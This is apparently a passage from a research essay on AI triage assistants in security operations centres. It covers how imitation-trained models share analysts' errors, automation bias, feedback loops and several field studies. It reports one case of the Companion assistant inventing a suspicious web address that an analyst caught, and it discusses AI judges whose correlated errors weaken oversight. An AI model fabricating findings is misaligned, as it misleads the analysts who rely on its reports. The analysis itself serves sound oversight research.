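The extra attacks that get through when scrutiny falls are all copying errors, because the analyst would have caught them working alone. An imitator that copies analysts imperfectly could cause more of these errors than the example suggests. With its cut-off at 50%, AACT predicted closure for about 22% of the alerts that Sophos's analysts had investigated. An analyst who accepted such a prediction about a real attack would make a copying error that checking the evidence might have prevented.

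Scrutiny also matters for an analyst who catches attacks that the rest of the team would miss. That analyst's *m* for those attacks is close to zero, even if their colleagues' *m* is close to one.

Seeing a suggestion can also raise *m*. Physicians in the dermatology study abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when the assistant was wrong. If careful analysts abandoned correct answers at the same rate, *m* would rise from 0.10 to about 0.42 for the assistant with unrelated errors, and from 0.64 to about 0.77 for the imitator. Even if they checked every suggestion, they would miss about 42 attacks with the first assistant and 77 with the imitator.

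*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) builds a theory around this kind of influence on engineers who review hazard analyses written by AI. An engineer who reads the AI's list first tends to think in its categories, spend most of the review verifying what is on it (Siddique estimates 60 to 70% of the effort), and doubt any hazard it omits. Managers may also allow less time because the first draft took minutes. In Siddique's model these four effects multiply, so if each left 80% of the engineer's ability intact, only 41% would remain. The model is theoretical, but it complicates the argument about shared mistakes. When an analyst and an assistant miss the same attack, the assistant's suggestion may have caused the analyst to miss it, even if they seem to have had the same blind spot.

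Telling these apart requires knowing what the analyst would have decided alone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals record clinicians' unaided diagnoses, run the model on the same cases, and compare both with a reference answer. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. Both are wrong in 15, about twice the seven expected by chance. That would make *m* 15 out of 75, or 0.20. They know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for its own cases.

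### How alike the mistakes of people and models are

The best evidence on this comes from image recognition. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five neural networks identify the objects in distorted pictures. They estimated that underlying confidence in each possible answer had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

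Because of this difference, a network somewhat less accurate than a person could still be a more useful partner than a second person. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgment as possible. Their networks learned from the pictures' correct labels, so they resemble outcome-trained assistants. The study didn't include an imitation-trained assistant, which would probably behave more like the second person. The study's correlations also describe confidence rather than mistakes, so they can't be used directly in the formula above.

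People's errors may be less alike in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, compared with an average of 0.77 between three AI models. If security analysts are as varied as forecasters, an assistant trained on one analyst's decisions would share few of a colleague's mistakes, so the colleague's scrutiny would be very useful.

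Even an assistant trained on outcomes will probably make errors that are correlated with analysts' errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 independently written versions of a program. Over a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, the lesions that radiologists find difficult to read on mammograms are also difficult for AI. An attack that closely resembles a business trip will be hard for any analyst or assistant to recognize.

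An assistant that sees the analyst's opinion before answering can also lose whatever independence it had. Amoei and colleagues analysed 58 cases from a randomised trial and found that a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A general model that reads an analyst's notes could therefore imitate the analyst without any training on past decisions.

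A SOC might try to avoid lost attention by having a second AI check the assistant's closures. Its attention wouldn't lapse, so *s* could be 1, but the share of attacks missed would still be *a* × *m*, and AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

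Later work supports this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. A second model could still catch slips, but a SOC shouldn't assume its opinion is independent without testing that.

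Choosing a more independent assistant also helps less if it is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of language models on the same claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly even though the correlation fell.

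In triage, a SOC can give up more accuracy for independence when its analysts check more of the assistant's suggested closures. Suppose it replaces the imitator from the table, which misses 10% of attacks, with a less accurate assistant whose errors are unrelated to the analysts'. If analysts check every closure, the replacement could miss up to 64% of attacks before the SOC did worse. If they check half, the limit is about 15%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) is therefore right that a weak detector can add safety when it catches what people overlook, but a SOC that uses one to suggest closures needs its analysts to keep checking.

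### AACT's missed incidents and its error rate

Mistakes do pass from analysts to a working system. During six months of live use at Sophos, AACT wrongly closed some alerts from real security incidents. In all but two cases, the same incident set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled, and Sophos learned of the missed incidents only afterwards.

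Two incidents are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and they are only the ones that somebody found. AACT also closed the alerts automatically, so no analyst had a chance to check them. The incidents show that an assistant can learn a wrong decision from analysts, but not that a careful analyst would have repeated it.

AACT's published false negative rate of 1.36% doesn't measure shared mistakes, because it depends on analysts' verdicts on a sample of alerts. If AACT and the analyst both closed a sampled alert that came from a real attack, the closure counted as correct.

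In the example of 1,000 attacks, an analyst working alone recognises 900. Of the 100 that each assistant would wrongly close, the analyst recognises 90 when the errors are unrelated and 36 when the assistant is an imitator. If the SOC treated the analyst's verdicts as the truth, it would calculate these miss rates:

| Assistant | True miss rate | Miss rate judged by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the analyst's | 10% | 90 / 900 = 10% |
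| Imitation-trained | 10% | 36 / 900 = 4% |

The imitator would look two and a half times as accurate as an equally good assistant. A SOC might therefore choose the imitator, or decide that its suggestions need little checking.

Asking more analysts to judge the sample would reveal individual slips but not a mistake they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar point about AI judges. An error they all share produces little disagreement and remains when their scores are averaged, and nobody can identify it from those scores without an outside reference or further assumptions.

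Looking for contradictions helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so researchers can count the error without knowing the answer. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so this test can't distinguish it from one that is right. Similarly, a SOC can notice when its analysts treat two identical alerts differently, but not when they wrongly close both.

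Customers' corrections give Sophos an outside check, but customers can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. An attacker could in principle exploit this by repeatedly imitating harmless activity until analysts closed the alerts out of habit. Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk low because a skilled attacker would more likely try to avoid setting off the detectors.

### What an assistant learns from hurried decisions

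Analysts may share mistakes because they work under the same time pressure. Agan and colleagues tested how time pressure affects what an algorithm learns. They had 981 people choose four films from a list of recommendations, and randomly gave each recommender a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast countdown clock, and others had 15 minutes.

Hurried participants favoured films recommended by members of their own group by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the other participants. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices and tested both on the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other algorithm ranked them only about one place higher.

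In a second experiment with 753 white men, the choices showed no statistically significant own-group preference, whether participants were hurried or not. But the algorithms ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher after training on hurried choices and 1.9 places higher after training on unhurried ones. An algorithm averages over many choices, so most random variation cancels out and a slight tendency becomes easier to see, which ranking then magnifies.

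An assistant can magnify analysts' tendencies in a similar way. Suppose hurried analysts close 55% of a certain kind of alert and investigate the rest. An assistant that always suggests the more common decision would suggest closing all of them. If the alerts came from real attacks, the assistant would miss all of them, while analysts working without it would catch 45%.

This comparison is limited because favouring one's own group is very different from skipping a device check, and no choice of film is objectively wrong. Quick decisions also aren't necessarily bad. Nine in ten triage times at Sophos fall between roughly one and 16 minutes, which could be plenty of time for a simple alert.

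If rushing causes mistakes, though, *m* depends on working conditions as well as on the assistant. If more time lowered *m* from 0.64 to 0.30, analysts who checked every suggestion would miss 30 attacks instead of 64. Careful checking would then help more than the earlier example suggests, but only if the SOC gave analysts time to look beyond their usual evidence.

### Whether pooling many analysts cancels their mistakes

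Defenders of imitation can reply that an assistant trained on a whole team's decisions need not repeat any one person's mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in chess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. With the limit at either 1000 or 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability.

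Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. If weak players make different mistakes but many of them see the right move, the right move gets the most votes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this idea on invented facts. They trained a model on statements from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

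Imitating a single analyst can have some of this benefit too. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) lists the long-standing finding that a statistical model of a judge can outperform the judge, because the model leaves out random variation from one occasion to the next. An assistant trained on Sam's own decisions could therefore avoid Sam's occasional slips, though it would keep Sam's habits.

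But none of this removes a mistake that most of the team makes. In the chess experiment, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the games. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. Analysts in one SOC often have the same training, tools and written procedures, so they can easily learn the same bad habit.

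Arbuzov gives a formula for how little a large group may add. If *k* judges have biases with correlation *r*, averaging their judgments removes bias only as well as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 2.8. In both cases, averaging reduces their random variation to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the group's verdicts look steady even when they are biased.

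Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to labels on which several analysts agree. For the same reason, this should reduce the damage from one analyst's mistake, but it would give the most weight to any mistake the whole team makes.

Suppose each analyst on a team misses 100 attacks in 1,000. Everyone misses the same 60, because those attacks look exactly like business travel. The other 40 are slips that differ from analyst to analyst. An assistant that learned the team's usual decision on each kind of alert would avoid nearly all the slips and miss only about 60 attacks, so it would be more accurate than any of the people who trained it. But those 60 would be the attacks that every analyst misses too. In the formula, *a* would be 0.06 and *m* would be 1, so the team would miss the same 60 attacks whether it checked every suggestion or none.

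## What studies of security analysts have found

Most studies of security analysts record what analysts think of assistants or how they use them. Only the few that compare analysts' answers with a known right answer can count the mistakes analysts catch. None of the assistants below learned from the decisions of the people who used it, so the studies show how analysts treat assistants in general. ContextBuddy comes closer to doing so, but it imitated simulated analysts and gave the volunteers who used it no verdict to accept.

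### What analysts and researchers expect

*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024) reviews 48 articles selected from an initial 599. The reviewers sorted the articles' contents into themes and drew up 16 requirements for automated tools, including that a tool should disclose its past reliability and its confidence in each recommendation. They note that technical approaches dominate the field, and their references on automation bias include Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's cockpit experiment. A review of this kind explains why researchers expect analysts to rely too much on automation, but it can't establish how often this happens.

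Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) later surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, asking whether people or machines should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. Analysts preferred to give the whole task to one or the other and showed little desire for anything in between. An assistant that suggests a verdict for an analyst to confirm falls in between. Analysts who would rather hand over the whole task might confirm its suggestions without much thought, and those who would rather work alone might ignore them. The survey measured preferences, so it can't show whether either happens.

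The 25 people interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), who held a full range of SOC roles, said that as they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied on the model too much. But knowing about a risk doesn't always change what people do, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation showed.

In a 2026 AI survey of 536 IT and security professionals by SANS, a security training organisation, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, according to OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks*. These included confident output that turned out to be wrong. People must have noticed those mistakes to report them, so some still scrutinise AI output, but a survey can't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

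The other survey found that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. On its *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page, Elastic warns that without such a workflow, analysts don't challenge AI answers that are confident and well formatted. That is plausible, but Elastic sells security software, and the two percentages measure how many SOCs have adopted AI, not how often analysts fail to challenge its answers.

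One experiment bears more directly on imitation, although it concerned judgments about software weaknesses, not alerts. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* tested whether people see more bias in a recommendation from an AI than in one from a person, and found no difference. Participants saw a recommendation as more biased only when they disagreed with it, and those with more security expertise tended to agree with the recommendations. If analysts judge triage suggestions in the same way, this supports the argument that they are unlikely to suspect errors the assistant shares with them. The researchers say they would need more experiments with experienced professionals before applying the results to practice.

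### What analysts ask language models to do

Analysts' queries are better evidence of how they use language models than surveys are. *LLMs in the SOC*, a 2026 study by Singh, Tariq and colleagues, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or generating commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, and only some analysts kept using the model regularly.

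Analysts averaged about 69 queries each, or seven a month, so an analyst who handles dozens of alerts a shift was not consulting the model about most of them. Summarizing the study in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) write that analysts used the model to interpret technical data and improve their writing, but made the decisions themselves.

This suggests that analysts who choose when to consult a model don't necessarily let it decide for them. But relying on its explanations could still lead them to the wrong decision. If the model described a malicious command as a routine update, an analyst might close the alert without asking the model for a verdict. The published themes show what analysts asked about but don't show whether they checked the answers.

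In a study that Banstola and colleagues also describe, Kramer and colleagues worked with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Incident summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts wrote summaries with the model, they needed less effort, and the summaries were more readable and consistent. The benefit depended on people who could supply what the model had left out or correct its errors.

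### An assistant in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues spent about 14 months in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students trained as first-line analysts, worked regular shifts, and built an assistant called the Companion based on the work they saw. Most of the other analysts were also students and worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

The Companion is a language model that can use a fixed set of tools. An analyst gives it a ticket, which is the SOC's record of an alert. The Companion checks outside addresses against threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, and identifies that machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them, and the analyst decides what goes into the final report.

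The Companion followed written instructions, called a system prompt, that set out the SOC's triage routine and the layout of the report. Analysts could also write their own versions. It was not trained on analysts' past decisions. An assistant that follows an analyst's instructions may produce familiar results, like one trained to imitate the analyst, but it doesn't learn mistakes that the analyst never wrote down. The study is therefore indirect evidence about assistants trained on past decisions.

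The researchers analysed 108 tickets that six other analysts ran through the Companion between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six ran 100 of those tickets. The SOC's managers chose relatively experienced analysts to reduce the risk of missing the Companion's errors. Using the Companion was voluntary, so the analysts may have picked tickets they expected it to handle well.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

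The researchers measured how much of each draft analysts kept by comparing its wording with that of the report the analyst filed. The median similarity, which they call draft reuse, was 96.7%. Analysts used the draft almost word for word in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63, and wrote their own report in the other ten. The similarity score overstates how much analysts kept, because even a report written from scratch scored about 50%. Both texts described the same incident and so shared addresses and other details.

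Analysts accepted the Companion's judgment less often than its text. They kept its verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation in 74. In the other 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action and filed a report that called for none. Median draft reuse in those 34 tickets was still 94.2%, so measuring reuse alone would miss most of this disagreement.

The published counts also imply how each type of verdict fared:

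| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, making 34 less serious and two more serious. They never overturned a verdict of "harmless", the kind that lets an attack through when it is wrong. These changes are evidence that analysts used their own judgment, but nearly all of them moved alerts closer to being closed.

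All 38 "harmless" verdicts may have been right, which would have left even the most careful analyst with nothing to overturn. If one such verdict in 100 were wrong, a set of 38 would still have a 68% chance of containing no errors. Banstola and colleagues did not have independent analysts redo the tickets, and they point out that the analysts who used the Companion can't independently judge its accuracy. The table therefore can't show how many wrong closures the analysts missed.

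### Deleted doubts and open conflicts

In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as harmless. Many of these deletions probably reflected local knowledge. Fifteen of the alerts came from the same detection, which flags a web address typical of a Cloudflare tunnel. Such a tunnel makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at a university set these up for ordinary reasons, but the Companion had no tool for finding this out.

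But attackers use the same tunnels as students, and one of the SOC's alerts lists this as the reason to investigate. Like any precedent, what analysts know about students' tunnels is only a starting estimate. Once an analyst deletes the doubt from the report, a colleague reading it can't tell whether the analyst identified a student or assumed there was one. An assistant trained on the filed verdicts would learn to close these alerts without learning how uncertain those verdicts were.

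In seven tickets, the Companion labeled the alert "malicious" but the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the Companion. A computer had contacted a legitimate service that reports a user's public IP address. Some malware also contacts such services, and the alert linked to background information about one example. The Companion treated that malware as present on the computer, even though it wrote in its own draft that no matching activity had been found there.

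The researchers regard the other six as judgment calls. Five were about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a detection that labels the traffic malicious. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. Closing a blocked attempt can be sensible even if it was hostile, because the SOC may have nothing left to do. These conflicts show that analysts were willing to disagree with the Companion, but not that they were right each time.

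In the best example of scrutiny, an analyst caught a suspicious web address that the Companion had made up. The address was not in the alert or in anything the Companion's tools had returned, but it fitted the pattern the alert described, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem by asking where the address had come from.

The researchers identified only one fabrication in the 108 tickets, and an analyst caught it. This shows that an analyst could catch a plausible invention during ordinary work, but one case is too few to estimate how often that happens. A made-up address also gives an analyst something to ask about, whereas a log that the Companion failed to search may not.

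### Screenshots, and checks that take less time

At first, analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in more than four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of the source page whenever the Companion looked something up. The Companion's language model writes only text and can't produce these images, so analysts could confirm a result without repeating the search.

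Use rose much higher afterwards. Over the last four weeks of the deployment, analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the Companion. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of the later tickets that the researchers analysed. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking, since analysts seem to have rejected an assistant that was slow to verify and accepted one that was quicker. But they also had a simpler reason to welcome the screenshots, because they always attached screenshots to their reports and no longer had to take them all themselves.

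A screenshot can confirm that a reputation service lists an address as clean, but not that the address was the right thing to look up or that a clean reputation makes the alert harmless. Analysts added at least one image of their own in 51 of the 108 tickets, and in 12 they filled in details about a device, user or message that the Companion's tools had failed to find. Some analysts were evidently still looking at evidence themselves. The researchers had no comparable record of what analysts opened when working without the Companion, so we can't tell whether analysts were looking at less evidence than before.

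### Better fit or lighter checking

Draft reuse was much higher when the Companion followed instructions that analysts had written themselves:

| Instructions | Tickets | Median draft reuse | Mean draft reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Some analysts wrote their own investigation routines into the Companion's instructions. It then gathered evidence in the order they preferred and presented it as they would have. This result is the most relevant to the worry about imitation.

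The drafts may have fitted analysts' preferences better. An analyst who likes short reports will cut a long draft and leave a short one alone, even if they check both equally carefully. The revised default supports this explanation. It kept the original's workflow and tools and changed only the report's layout, after analysts had said what they wanted to read. Its median reuse was about 24 percentage points higher than the original's, so layout alone may explain most of the gap.

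The other possible explanation is that analysts checked familiar drafts less. A report that follows an analyst's own routine contains few surprises, so the analyst may paste it in after a glance. Banstola and colleagues write that the more analysts shaped the Companion's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. They treat this as a benefit, but it would be a concern if the Companion wasn't accurate enough to justify the extra trust.

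Draft reuse can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it measures what analysts changed, not what they read. Suppose an analyst receives 100 drafts, five of which are wrong. If she catches and rewrites all five and reuses 98% of each of the others, her median reuse is 98%. Her median would be the same if she read nothing and reused 98% of every draft. Her mean reuse would differ by only about two percentage points, since a rewritten report still scores around 50%.

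The three groups of tickets may also have differed in other ways. Analysts chose which instructions to use, and three people supplied nearly all the tickets, so a difference between instructions may partly reflect who used them. The Companion and the analysts' experience with it also changed over the summer. In nine tickets, analysts started again under different instructions, perhaps because they disliked the first draft. The researchers could have separated fit from lighter checking only by assigning the instructions at random and knowing which drafts were wrong.

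### Why the researchers were reassured

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much and fail to verify it. Analysts were suspicious of the Companion's reports until they could check them visually. They also changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with, and identified several mistakes. This is good evidence against the view that analysts will accept anything an assistant suggests, but weaker evidence against a modest loss of scrutiny, which could occur even if analysts frequently overruled alarms.

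Analysts also had reason to be cautious, because the university had not officially approved the Companion and they used it at their own risk. The researchers acknowledge that trust might change if management formally adopted it. They had also built the Companion and worked alongside its users, which could have affected what analysts told them and how the researchers interpreted it.

Analysts had begun to depend on the Companion by the end of the study. One of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The same analyst said that it took over boring procedural work and left time to examine tickets in more depth. This supports the hope that analysts will put the time they save into more thorough work, but it is only one person's impression.

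The timings don't show how much of any time saved came from reading less evidence. This analyst's median time from loading a ticket to closing it was 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another's was 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. A third took 20.6 minutes, longer than their estimate for a routine ticket and at the low end of their estimate for a complex one. The first two analysts probably did save time, because the measured times include interruptions and the time the Companion took to run. Some of that saving would come from no longer copying addresses between browser tabs, but some could come from reading less evidence.

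### Trust in a simulated SOC

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how reliance on an AI tool develops from one alert to the next. Participants triaged alerts in a simulated SOC while the tool made recommendations about priority and severity. Some alerts were clearly harmless or malicious, while others were borderline or deliberately misleading. The researchers recorded decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool, and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning. Participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were SOC analysts.

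Some participants accepted more of the tool's recommendations as the session went on, decided faster, and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others lost trust after early mistakes and kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was right. Once participants settled into either pattern, they tended to stay in it. Participants were also more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and frequent high-confidence recommendations sped up the move towards automatic acceptance.

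If early experience matters this much, a self-trained assistant that often agrees with an analyst in the first few weeks could make the analyst more likely to accept its later suggestions. This assumes that early agreement has the same effect as early accuracy, which the experiment did not test. The result also complicates the 2024 review's advice that tools should disclose their confidence, since showing confidence may persuade people as well as inform them.

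The evidence for these patterns is limited. Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, yet they compare participants who saw misleading recommendations early with participants who saw correct ones. If everyone did see the same sequence, the groups may have differed in whether they noticed the early mistakes. People who noticed them may have been more careful from the start, so the mistakes may not have made them careful.

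Faster decisions don't prove that scrutiny fell, either. Participants were getting used to the interface, which could explain some of the speed, and the tool became more accurate later in the task, so accepting more of its recommendations could have been reasonable. The misleading alerts could have provided a direct measure of scrutiny, but the published results show how often participants accepted or overrode recommendations, not how many misleading alerts they caught.

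*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes another small study, in which one focus group made security decisions without help and another used a language model. The model improved accuracy on routine decisions. It also seemed to increase automation bias, especially among participants who scored lower on a questionnaire about how well they recover from stress. This suggests that some people are more prone to automation bias than others, but two exploratory groups are too few to establish how much more.

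### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

The largest of these experiments is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The Alliance, a not-for-profit security organisation, randomly assigned 148 people with varying levels of SOC experience to investigate alerts with or without an AI tool from Dropzone AI. Each participant handled two alerts. One was about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other was about failed logins to Microsoft Entra that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords on many accounts.

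Dropzone AI had an interest in the outcome. According to a Cloud Security Alliance (2025) press release, the company is a corporate member that "supports the project" and has no influence on the content of the Alliance's research. The Alliance's analysts processed the data and scored participants against model answers from experts. These arrangements reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it, because the study tested a sponsor's product on two chosen scenarios.

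Participants who used the tool were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), they were 97% accurate on the first alert, compared with 86% for those without it, and 85% accurate on the second, compared with 81%.

The accuracy rates imply that the tool's users were about 13% more accurate on the first alert and 5% more accurate on the second, but the press release gives 22% and 29%. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes the larger figures as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so they may come from a different measure. The difference of four percentage points on the second alert could also be due to chance. It amounts to about three people if the groups were equal in size and each accuracy rate is the share of participants who reached the right answer.

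The tool's users also produced more thorough work. From the first alert to the second, scores for completing the key investigative steps fell 16% among people with the tool and 29% among people without it. The Alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue. But the second alert was a different kind of case, and a tool that gathers evidence can keep a report complete even if its user pays less attention.

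Participants in both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. The Alliance takes this as a sign that the improvement came from real efficiency, not over-reliance. Equal confidence can't show that, because someone who accepts a wrong verdict may feel as sure as someone who has verified a correct one.

The study was also unlikely to detect over-reliance. It covered alerts where an analyst has to validate a malicious finding. If the tool's finding was right, a participant who copied it without checking would have scored well. None of the four objective measures (accuracy, speed, completeness and detail) distinguishes participants who verified the tool's findings from those who simply accepted them. The Alliance could have tested whether the same participants checked the findings by having the tool wrongly label one of the two attacks harmless.

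## What happens when analysts and assistants learn from each other

When developers retrain an assistant that imitates analysts, the new training data may include decisions that analysts made while seeing the old version's suggestions. If those suggestions made the analysts less careful, the new version learns from less careful decisions.

In the Lisbon case, the assistant suggests "close: employee travelling", and the analyst accepts without opening the calendar. The SOC records only that an analyst closed the alert, just as it would if the analyst had phoned the employee first. At the next retraining, the closure counts as one more human judgment that such sign-ins are harmless, so the new assistant is slightly more likely to suggest closing them.

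*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an "ML model feedback loop", in which a decision affects a model by changing the data that later train or test it. An assistant trained on outcomes comes closer to avoiding this loop, because a stolen password is stolen whatever the analyst decided. But SOCs often learn what caused an alert only when somebody investigates it, so analysts' decisions still affect which outcomes the assistant can learn from.

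In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), security analysts sorted emails that users had reported as suspicious, some with an AI agent's help and some without. Analysts with the agent were just as diligent about emails it classified as malicious, but less diligent about those it classified as harmless. They agreed with its "harmless" verdicts much more often than the control group did. Some of that extra agreement may have been correct, so it doesn't prove that they missed more attacks. But if a SOC stored the "harmless" verdicts they accepted as human decisions, many of those decisions would partly reflect the agent's output.

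Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn about the same problem in *Bias in the Loop*. In their labelling experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect on performance. They point out that labels made this way train later AI systems, so wrong suggestions that people accept can become part of the next model. They add that researchers often judge such labels by how well several people agree, which can overstate the labels' quality if everyone saw the same suggestion.

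### Three rounds with the same number of attacks

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts of one kind every month, 20 of them from real attacks. Without an assistant, analysts investigate 200 alerts, including 16 of the 20 from real attacks, and close the other 800. An assistant trained on these decisions suggests whatever analysts usually did, so it suggests closing every alert of this kind. It also shows the share of these alerts that analysts closed the month before.

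As that share rises, analysts check fewer suggestions and accept the rest. They judge the alerts they do check just as well as before.

| Month | Suggestions checked | Alerts investigated | Recorded closure rate | Real attacks | Attacks investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | none shown | 200 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| First | 750 | 150 | 85% | 20 | 12 |
| Second | 500 | 100 | 90% | 20 | 8 |
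| Third | 250 | 50 | 95% | 20 | 4 |

In the third month, attacks are as common as before and analysts miss 16 of them instead of four, yet the records make these alerts look safer than they used to. The assistant's suggestion never changed, but the assistant also seems to have improved, because its suggestion matches 95% of analysts' decisions that month, compared with 80% before they started using the assistant.

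The closure rate keeps rising only because of the assumption that analysts check a smaller share of the suggestions each month. If they always checked three-quarters of them, the rate would rise once, to 85%, and stay there.

The closure rate can also rise for a good reason, such as a new block at the network's edge that makes a known threat harmless. Tests may not show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues train and test their triage system on analysts' decisions from separate periods, which is a sensible way to keep the test answers out of the training data. But if analysts had seen an assistant's suggestions during the later period, the assistant would score higher on this kind of test because it had influenced their decisions.

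Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers have only partly worked out how to feed analysts' decisions back into detectors and filters. They say the field still lacks an auditable way to do this without causing "suppression drift" or blind spots that an attacker could control.

### How a slight bias grew

In the example, analysts who check an alert still judge it as well as ever, so the SOC could undo the damage by having them go back to checking every alert. That would not work if the assistant had also changed the analysts' own judgment. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports such a change in people who interacted with AI.

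Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. After training on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When the researchers changed a few of those labels so that 53% were "more sad", its bias matched that of the labels. But when they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", the model answered "more sad" every time, because it had nothing to learn except which label was more common. Hurried triage decisions could have the same effect, as in the earlier example of analysts who closed 55% of one kind of alert.

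Another 50 people then did the task with the biased model. On each of 300 trials, they answered, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model, and 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad" in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer on that trial, so they weren't simply copying it.

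The researchers repeated the experiment with other people's answers in place of the model's. These people had studied the original participants' answers but did not detectably exaggerate the bias. The researchers also misled some participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after disagreement | First answers that were "more sad" |
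|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | AI | 33% | 61.4% in the last block |
| Biased model | Person | 17% | 55.3% in the last block |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% in the last block |
| People | Person | 11% | 51.5% on average, with no detectable drift |

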